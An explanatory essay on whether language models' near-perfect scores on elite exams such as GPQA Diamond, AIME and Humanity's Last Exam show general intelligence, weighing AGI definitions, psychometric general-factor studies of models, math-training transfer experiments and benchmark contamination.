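# Whether success on elite exams shows general intelligence, and consistency as a test of it

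## The exams, the scores and the claim drawn from them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Definitions differ on how broad that range must be and how well the system must perform. Since 2023, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have gone from poor to near-perfect marks on several exams that trained people find hard, including graduate science questions and competition mathematics. Some people conclude that the systems are generally intelligent, or very nearly so. Others conclude that they are not, because they still get some simple things wrong. Both sides mostly accept the marks but disagree about what they are evidence of. That depends on what the exams contain, what "general" means, and whether inferring general intelligence from exam marks, which works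 tolerably well for people, also works for machines.

### Four exams

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the hardest part of the larger GPQA collection that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who held a PhD or were working towards one wrote the questions. Other experts in the same field then tried them, as did capable people from other fields, who had unlimited use of web search. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gives the human baselines that most people quote, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%.

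Those two figures describe the wider collection. Rein and colleagues formed Diamond by keeping questions that the experts agreed on and most non-experts missed, and on that subset the experts scored about 81% and the non-experts about 22%. Neither pair of figures is a clean measure of human performance, because the wider collection includes some faulty questions and the Diamond scores come from the same people whose answers were used to select the questions. The team said it built the collection to study how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. In Science News' 2025 article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Rein accepts that the benchmarks developers report are reasonable for comparing models, but adds that they "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world".

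The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for school students who have done well on an earlier exam. The Mathematical Association of America sets it and uses the results to pick entrants for the national olympiad. Students have three hours to solve 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Markers check only that number, so the AIME is easy to score by machine, but a correct answer reached by bad reasoning earns full credit.

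The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) closes that loophole. Countries send teams of up to six school students, who work on six problems over two days and write out full proofs. Markers award up to seven points for each proof, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had earned 35 points, enough for gold, from the olympiad's own coordinators. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, based on grading by former medallists it had recruited.

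Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is by far the broadest of the four exams. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected its questions through an open call with a prize pool of $500,000. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* describes nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. A question advanced only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and reviewers with graduate degrees then reduced the number further. The published exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The tasks include naming Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology and, according to SciTechDaily's *Don’t Panic Yet* (2026), translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions and identifying tiny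 anatomical structures in birds. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer, which a second language model checks against the answer key.

HLE's authors removed the questions that the models of 2024 could answer, so those models were bound to do badly on the rest. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best system at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, and that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by February 2026. The rise is real, but the low starting point is partly a result of this filtering.

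HLE is also the only one of the four exams whose creators directly addressed AGI. Scale AI's page states that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions but "would not alone suggest" that a system can do research by itself or is an AGI. Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist who contributed a question, called doing well on HLE necessary but not sufficient for true intelligence in a machine, in a statement quoted by Live Science. HLE's creators also hold that it is not sufficient, but "necessary" looks too strong. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields, and nobody is an expert in a hundred fields, so if general intelligence required a high mark on the whole exam, no human would have it.

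### Where the scores stand

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. AIME scores rose even faster. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, reports OpenAI's own figure of 100% for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 problems without tools.

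Once most leading models score near the top of a test, it no longer separates them, and evaluators switch to other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and the full HLE as "Legacy Evaluations". The company's main index uses HLE-Diamond instead, a set of 1,000 open-answer questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Developers have shifted too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with tests of professional work and of science done at a computer terminal. So the newest models have fewer scores on the classic exams than their predecessors did, and the latest figures come from several different systems.

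The two independent sources for GPQA Diamond scores are Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations. The leaderboard site LLM Reference lists Epoch AI's October 2026 result for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page gives a 2026 AIME score for a model that anyone can download, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives an HLE-Diamond figure.

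| Exam | System | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.4% | Epoch AI (independent) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis (independent) |
| AIME 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 89.2% | Google DeepMind (developer's own) |
| HLE-Diamond | Gemini 4 Neon | 71.3% | Google (developer's own) |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second, so Neon is not the top system on that exam. Gemma 4 is far from the frontier, but its AIME score is interesting because a fairly small open model now does what only the best systems could do not long ago. Google DeepMind reports 20.8% on the same problems for the previous Gemma, which is about the same size.

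Small differences between top scores are not meaningful. Each question on GPQA Diamond counts for half a percentage point, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra's score and the 95.3% that Artificial Analysis records for Gemini 3.8 Flash is two questions.

Epoch AI has checked whether developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond can be trusted. It compared published scores for eight models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The check would catch large inflation more easily than small, since Epoch's runs have a standard error of two to three points. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were slightly above Epoch's. The check also covers only one exam and none of the current models. Still, the published GPQA Diamond scores are not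 made up. The check does not show whether models could earn them partly because the questions had leaked into their training data.

Models score above human experts on GPQA Diamond, whichever human baseline is used. They have not yet reached expert level on HLE, at least if the comparison is with specialists answering in their own subjects. But a single model answers the whole exam, while the 90% figure comes from many people, each answering within one field.

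### What "general" might mean

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser distinguishes the breadth of an ability from its level, which discussions of AGI tend to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate but, on this way of thinking, general, because one could ask them for almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with those models, as he and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. On that view, the models were already general when they were failing the exams, and the higher scores since then show only that their level has risen.

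Other definitions ask for more, and exam marks count differently under each.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), where V is the reward that an agent π can expect to collect in an environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The sum covers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Nobody can calculate it, because K is not computable. Under this definition, a perfect exam score determines only a few terms of an infinite sum, because exams are one narrow family of environments, in which the agent reads a question, produces an answer and stops. The score doesn't determine the terms for environments in which the agent must act many times and deal with the consequences.

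In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI. They rate a system by its generality and by its performance compared with skilled adults. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. An elite exam is good evidence of performance but weak evidence of generality, because a system can score far above the median on graduate chemistry questions and may still be below it at most other tasks.

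In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This requires less expertise than the exams do, since a well-educated adult fails GPQA. But it requires a wider range of abilities, because the same adult can remember last week, follow a film and learn a new card game. Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten cognitive domains, several of which no written exam tests, so a top mark in graduate physics exceeds what the definition requires in one domain and leaves others unmeasured.

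Some definitions of AGI are based on work. Science News describes how the idea of AGI narrowed from any task a person can do, including fixing a car, to tasks a person can do at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable ones among those. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Exam scores are evidence of AGI in this sense only if people or machines that answer hard questions can also do the jobs in which such questions arise. One early test of that assumption was discouraging. In December 2025 OpenAI released FrontierScience, which pairs 100 olympiad-style science problems with 60 research tasks that should each take at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research tasks, The Decoder reported. Some of that gap may reflect the marking, since the olympiad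 answers are single terms or numbers while a model grades the research tasks on a ten-point rubric. The figures are also a year old, and the field changes quickly. More direct evidence about work is now available from coding and office-style tasks, which make up half the weight of Artificial Analysis' current index.

### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the news conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports both remarks.

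Brockman based the claim on Astra's skill at operating a computer and its performance on ARC-AGI-3, rather than on GPQA or the AIME. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system must work out for itself how unfamiliar puzzle environments behave. OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-grade mathematics problems. These are better grounds than a science quiz, because ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test learning rather than existing knowledge. But the claim still infers general intelligence from test scores, and critics challenged that inference.

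Some of them criticized the score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depended on a proprietary harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls. With the benchmark's neutral harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called Astra the best model it had ever tested but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

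Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only one part of what people can do. He doubted that any single test could cover the rest, and was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" by asking which humans, at what, and with what tools. In her view, nobody can say that Astra has reached AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against.

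Walsh and Johnson both object to the headline claim, but their objections conflict. If Johnson is right that there is nothing stable to measure, then Walsh's example of the eight-year-old cannot settle the matter either, because a list of childish errors shows that Astra is not AGI only if AGI excludes making them. Musser's article has the same difficulty. Ben Goertzel, who helped to make AGI a research field, finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, would expect a truly intelligent system to need far less reading and computing power than today's systems do. These are two further standards, and an exam mark does not show that a system meets either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

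### Two arguments

People seldom spell out the argument from exam scores to general intelligence. In November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on HLE, Google described this as PhD-level reasoning. The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* went further and called HLE a test designed to identify superintelligence, which its creators had never said it was. Tung Nguyen of Texas A&M University, who wrote 73 of the exam's public questions, said in a university article carried by SciTechDaily that when systems do very well on human benchmarks, "it's tempting to think they're approaching human-level understanding". Stated in full, this reasoning has three premises, and this report calls it the exam argument.

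1. The system scores at or above expert level on elite exams.
2. In people, such scores go with wide ability.
3. What holds of people here holds of the system.
4. So the system has wide ability.

Recent scores establish the opening premise for GPQA Diamond and the AIME. The claim about people is empirical, and psychologists have long studied it. The argument depends mostly on the step from people to machines. A student who can solve olympiad problems learned to do so with a human brain, over a human life, while also acquiring thousands of skills that exams don't test. A language model acquired its skill differently, and it may or may not have acquired the others.

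A defender could reply that the argument hardly needs the comparison with people, since HLE alone covers more than a hundred subjects. That is a good reply about breadth of subject matter. But the questions all take the same form, a short question with a known answer, so inferring an ability to plan a project or notice that a question makes no sense still requires the premise about people. Even with that premise, the conclusion is only "wide ability", and whether that amounts to AGI depends on the definition used.

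The rival argument starts from the failures. Call it the consistency argument.

1. A general intelligence would perform consistently.
2. Current systems do not perform consistently.
3. So current systems are not general intelligences.

This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides new evidence for the claim about current systems. It tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time on a whole family of similar questions.

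The word "consistently" is a problem because it can mean doing about equally well across different domains, getting the same task right on every attempt, performing the same from one day to the next, or carrying a skill over from the exam to messier settings. A system might pass on one of these and fail on another. The required level of consistency is also unclear. If it means never failing at anything easy, current systems plainly lack it, but so do people. If it means being about as consistent as people are, the requirement is more plausible, but showing that the systems fall short then requires measuring people as well as machines.

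The two conclusions are compatible, since a system could have wide ability and still fall short of general intelligence because that ability is unreliable or has gaps. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, seems to hold a similar view. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", where "jagged" means performing well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder.

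## Whether good marks go with wide ability, in people and in machines

### What a person's mark predicts

When someone does well on a hard exam, most people infer that she is able in other ways too, and they are usually right. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score above average on one test of mental ability tend to score above average on others, including tests that look unrelated. People with better verbal skills, for example, tend to have better spatial skills and better memories. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts the other exactly. Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the correlation between pairs of human ability tests averages about 0.45 to 0.50.

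The exam argument is right that high scores tend to go with wide ability in people, but the link is looser than it may sound. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average on one (roughly the top 2%) will on average score one standard deviation above average on the other (roughly the top 16%). If scores follow a bell curve, about one in eight of these people will be below average on the second test. These figures describe ordinary ability tests. Scores on an olympiad paper, for which contestants train for years, may be less closely related to their other abilities.

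### How a factor comes out of a table

Spearman proposed that a single variable, g or the general factor, underlies the correlations. Whether or not he was right, anyone can calculate the factor as a summary of them. Suppose a large group of people take four tests and their scores correlate like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
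| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Memory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

When all four tests are put on the same scale, each with an average of 0 and a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1, the total variance is 4. The aim is to find one combined score that captures as much of that total as possible, with the squares of the four weights adding up to 1. Equal weights of one half give the combined score a variance of 2.35, which is the sum of all sixteen numbers in the table divided by four (9.4 / 4). Giving a little more weight to vocabulary and arithmetic, which correlate best with the other tests, raises the variance to 2.37, the maximum possible.

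Statisticians call this best combination the first principal component. It accounts for 2.37 of the total variance of 4, or 59%. That share would be 25% if the four tests were unrelated, because every combination would then have a variance of 1, and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. A test's correlation with the combined score is called its loading, which here is 0.83 for both vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.75 for puzzles and 0.65 for memory. Factor analysis, a closely related method, excludes the part of each score that no other test shares, so it usually gives a somewhat smaller percentage.

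The share also falls as tests are added, so at the same average correlation, a short list of tests looks more unified than a long one. If k tests all correlate at r, the first component's share is r + (1 − r)/k. The invented tests correlate at 0.45 on average, and four such tests give 59%, but twelve would give only 50%. In people, Ilić and Gignac put the general factor's usual share at 40% to 50%.

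Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause it. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, argued that tests could correlate without such a capacity because each draws on an overlapping sample of many small processes. Others hold that abilities strengthen one another during childhood. The dispute hardly matters for judging a person, because the correlations hold whatever produces them, and g predicts educational attainment and job performance.

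The reason good marks go with wide ability in people matters a good deal once the test-taker is a machine. If a shared cause produces the correlation in people, and machines have that cause too, the correlation should carry over to them. But nobody really knows the cause, so researchers have to measure the correlation again in machines.

### The same analysis with models in place of people

Several groups have now done that, treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

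In an early study in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on HELM, a large collection of language tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between tests in that study was 0.56, and that the analysis produced three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest, accounted for 33% of the variance that the tests had in common. The later studies report shares of the total variance, so their figures aren't comparable with this one.

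Ilić and Gignac used far more models. For a version of their paper revised in 2024, they downloaded scores from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and discarded near-duplicates until 591 of 3,862 entries remained. They picked 12 tests to represent fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Looser samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave similar results, so the finding was not peculiar to one sample. However, many entries on the site are adapted or merged versions of other models, so 591 models are less independent than 591 people would be.

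Studies of newer models have also found a single factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks in six domains, including humour, storytelling and problem solving, and also found one factor.

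Krakauer's study covers the longest stretch of time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Developers don't report every score for every model, so more than half of his table is empty. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of these tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many school and university subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. He checked this against chance with parallel analysis, which shuffles the scores within each test thousands of times and records how large a component the random data produce, and found that the real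 component was far larger.

| Source | Test-takers | Tests | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual figure for people | People | Varied ability tests | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 models | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | 90% (77% after removing the trend over time) |

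Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. It compared model rankings on each pair of 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Epoch AI gives this agreement as its reason for publishing the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of "general capability" so that people can compare models even when no single test is both hard enough for the newer ones and easy enough for the older ones. The index correlates strongly with nearly every benchmark, as expected, because it is calculated from them.

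This is the best evidence for the exam argument. Krakauer's short list of tests explains only part of the difference between 90% and the human figure, since five human tests correlating at 0.5 would give 60%. A score on one benchmark predicts scores on others better among language models than among people. A model's lead on GPQA Diamond very probably shows more than skill at GPQA Diamond, because the same model will usually lead on programming and general knowledge as well.

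### Whether the factor is weakening

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the first component's share of the variance on the five tests. The share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the next six months. He thinks developers had all been training ever larger versions of one design, and then began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, code or the use of tools.

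That is plausible, and if it continued, an exam mark would become a poorer guide to everything else. But each period contains seven models, and Krakauer's tests show that a general component exists in both periods, not that its share differs between them. Any difference could also come from rising scores. The average rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and scores vary less when most models are near the top of a test, which can weaken its correlations with everything else. For the period from September 2024, he reports 64% on a list of four tests, but this comes from only four models, and he says that no significance test is possible.

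Krakauer also subtracts the general component and examines what remains. Seven of the ten correlations between the five tests then turn negative, including one of −0.80 between school arithmetic and GPQA Diamond. He interprets these as trade-offs, in which a model gets better at one kind of task and worse at another. The negative correlations could also come from the subtraction itself. All five tests had almost equal weight in the component, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, and if some are positive, others have to be negative. Five remainders with equal spread that add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

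The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with GPQA Diamond, and school arithmetic correlates with programming. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes a second component, smaller than the dominant first one. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, and weak at vision and perhaps mathematics. This result is of borderline statistical significance, and parallel analysis found no second component in any of Krakauer's data.

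### Are the tests too alike?

Most of the benchmarks in these studies consist of text, code or mathematics. If they all measured nearly the same thing, we would expect to find a general factor, but it would cover only a narrow range of abilities.

Epoch AI's figures are evidence against the simplest version of this worry. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, which is not much lower. The creative tasks are further evidence against it, since writing a joke is very different from answering a chemistry question. Beaty and colleagues also tested reasoning with made-up alphabets and removed from the creative scores whatever the reasoning scores could predict. One factor still accounted for 77% of what was left. When they gave five tasks to both people and models, the models' creativity was more uniform across tasks than the people's.

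Beaty and colleagues compared the creativity scores with several measures from Artificial Analysis. The mathematics index tracked creativity least closely, with a rank correlation of 0.53, and a test of academic questions that include images tracked it most closely, at 0.85. A correlation of 0.53 is about what one finds between two ability tests in people, so a model's AIME mark predicts how well it writes, but only about as well as a person's mark would predict that person's writing.

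All of those creative tasks were in text, and there is less evidence for other kinds of task. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, a standard puzzle in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. When the puzzles were presented as pictures, the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With at most ten models, the true correlation could be anything from clearly negative to strongly positive, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the factor extends to tasks nobody has included.

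### Differences between models, and what one model can do

The most serious problem with this evidence is that a general factor describes how test-takers differ from one another, not what any one of them can do. A wider choice of tests would not fix this.

Ilić and Gignac note that researchers have found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. A dog that beats other dogs at one task, for example, tends to beat them at others, but nobody infers from this that the cleverest dog has most of the abilities that people have.

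Factor analysis cannot detect a weakness that all models share, however large, because calculating a correlation begins by subtracting each test's average, which removes the information about how well the group did. Suppose every model scored far below an ordinary child on a new test, but the models finished in the same order as on GPQA Diamond. The correlation would be high, and the general factor would look stronger than before. If every model scored zero, the test would have no spread, and researchers would have to leave it out.

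A person who gets good marks is probably above average at other things too. That implies a great deal, because the average person can remember a conversation, find the kitchen and notice when a question makes no sense. A language model with good marks is probably above average only compared with other language models, which implies no more ability than the average language model has.

Benchmark scores can predict very well which models will do best on other tests without showing that several will fail at something people find easy. In another of the tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the test-taker opens boxes one at a time, avoiding any already ruled out. The models received a full record of their past moves, so they had nothing to memorise. Eleven people who had the same record averaged 0.98 out of 1. When the boxes appeared as a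 picture, several models scored near zero on the harder version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture, although the text added no information. Yet the same ten models' combined scores on the three adapted tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. These were models from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

In 2024 Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed redefining AGI as the positive correlation between abilities, which is how psychology defines general intelligence, rather than as a level of performance. By that definition, the weak models of 2023 were already part of an AGI phenomenon. The proposal is coherent, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a system can do most of what people can. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence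 or only accumulated achievement.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance over the whole range of tasks that matter. This definition is closer to what the exam argument needs, because it describes a single model without assuming a hidden trait or comparing the model with rivals. As with Legg and Hutter's definition, elite exams cover only a narrow part of that range. Dhar and colleagues also argue that benchmarks of intelligence predict practical performance poorly, citing charts in which models rank differently on abstract puzzles and on users' preferences. As a general claim about benchmarks, this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's correlations.

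### Size, date and money

Newer models are better at almost everything, because developers keep adding data and computing power. A table that mixes models from 2020 and 2025 will therefore show strong correlations between any two skills that have both improved, even if improving one does nothing for the other. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores correlate in the same way, because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that, in its own figures, benchmarks whose results span many years will correlate more highly for this reason.

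Krakauer tested how much of his factor comes from scores rising over time. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance on school arithmetic and 72% on GPQA Diamond. After he removed this trend, all ten correlations were still positive and the general component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so the trend inflates the factor but doesn't fully explain it. The 92% and 77% he found within short periods, when scores had little time to rise, support the same conclusion.

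Adjusting for release date doesn't account for size and budget, which can differ enormously between models released in the same month. In the 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores, with diminishing returns. Beaty and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between size and creativity among 42 models whose sizes were public. The general factor may largely reflect how much a developer spent on making a model better at everything.

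Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and for prediction the reason may not matter. It matters a great deal if a developer spends its money on making a model good at one thing. In a country where every school teaches every subject, marks in mathematics are a fair guide to marks in history, but they would be a worse guide for pupils at a cramming school that taught only mathematics. The correlations among models come from models whose developers mostly wanted them to be good at many things, so they cannot show what happens when a developer aims at the exam, though an experiment can.

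### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that had improved at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other kinds of task. But the models differed in size, design and data, so the survey could not isolate the cause.

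For a controlled comparison, the researchers trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same set of about 47,000 problems, all of them in mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions that a larger model had written, and the researchers used only those with correct final answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions, and training strengthened whatever had led to a correct answer. The table gives some of the scores in per cent. The imitation column is for the version trained on the larger model's long, step-by-step solutions.

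| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The reinforcement-learning column gives the exam argument some support. Practice at mathematics raised scores by 15 points in graduate science and 11 in programming, with no training in either, so a defender can fairly say that something more general than mathematics improved. But the gains were smaller on tasks less like mathematics, at under three points on medical questions and under one on following instructions.

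Huan and colleagues summarise such gains in a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on a group of other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tests that need little reasoning, the index for reinforcement learning was +29%. Nearly all of that comes from one test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The relative gain is huge because the starting score was so low. Without that test the index would be about +5%. Planning questions have a similar problem. The untrained model scored 11% and both trained versions scored over 65%, but the untrained model probably often failed to give its answer in the required form, since base models have not learned to behave like assistants.

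The imitation version improved at mathematics almost as much, but it lost 27 points on following instructions and nearly 30 on common sense about time. The researchers traced the losses by checking which words each version chose that the original model would have ranked lower. In a resignation email to a boss, the reinforcement-learning version departed from the original's ranking at 14 word-pieces and the imitation version at 158. The imitation version had learned to deliberate over everything, so many of its departures were words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that belong in a long calculation.

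The two trained versions are one point apart on AIME 2025 and less than two apart on GPQA Diamond. Nobody could tell from those marks which one had become markedly worse at following instructions. A teacher who saw the same marks from two students would have no reason to suspect such a decline in either, because people don't normally lose their common sense when they learn mathematics.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the leading systems, because the controlled comparison used one fairly small model. Companies that sell general assistants also train them on many kinds of task and test them on many more, so they would probably notice damage on this scale. Even in the good result, the model had most of its wide ability before the mathematics training that produced its new AIME mark. It had already been trained on a vast amount of text, and it followed instructions correctly 69% of the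 time before the mathematics training and 70% afterwards.

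## How a high mark can arise without the ability it stands for

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures the ability people take it to measure. A driving test has high construct validity as a measure of driving ability, because the examiner watches the candidate drive. A written test on road signs has less, because although most people who pass it can drive fairly well, someone who has never sat in a car could also pass.

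Current systems score at or above expert level on GPQA Diamond and the AIME, as the exam argument assumes. But the marks matter only if they reflect ability, so the argument depends on a stronger premise, that the systems are as good as experts at the kind of problem these exams contain. That premise could be false even if every published mark is accurate.

### Questions in the training data

The most obvious way to get a high mark without the ability is to have seen the questions. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on text from much of the public web, where people post exam questions, answers and worked solutions. Even a new exam may contain questions that resemble older ones. *MathArena* (2025), which tested more than 50 models on recent mathematics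 contests, found eight of the AIME 2025 problems online in a similar form, though these were mostly easy and didn't affect the overall results.

Contamination can be looked for by comparing marks on old and new exams. On AIME 2024, which many of the models could have seen, *MathArena* found that many scored above expectation, often by 10% to 20%. Such gaps are suspicious but hard to interpret. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a reasoning model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% on the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training data ended. The drop suggests that the model remembered some of the older problems, but it also finished its reasoning far less often on the new ones (37% of the time, against 62%). Whenever it did finish a 2025 problem, its answer was right.

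The only visible sign of memory was that the model correctly answered 6.6% of the old problems it had not finished. Those answers contributed about 2.5 of the 58.5 points. It got none of the 19 unfinished problems from 2025 right, but with a 6.6% success rate that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The comparison also can't rule out that memory helped the model finish some of the old problems.

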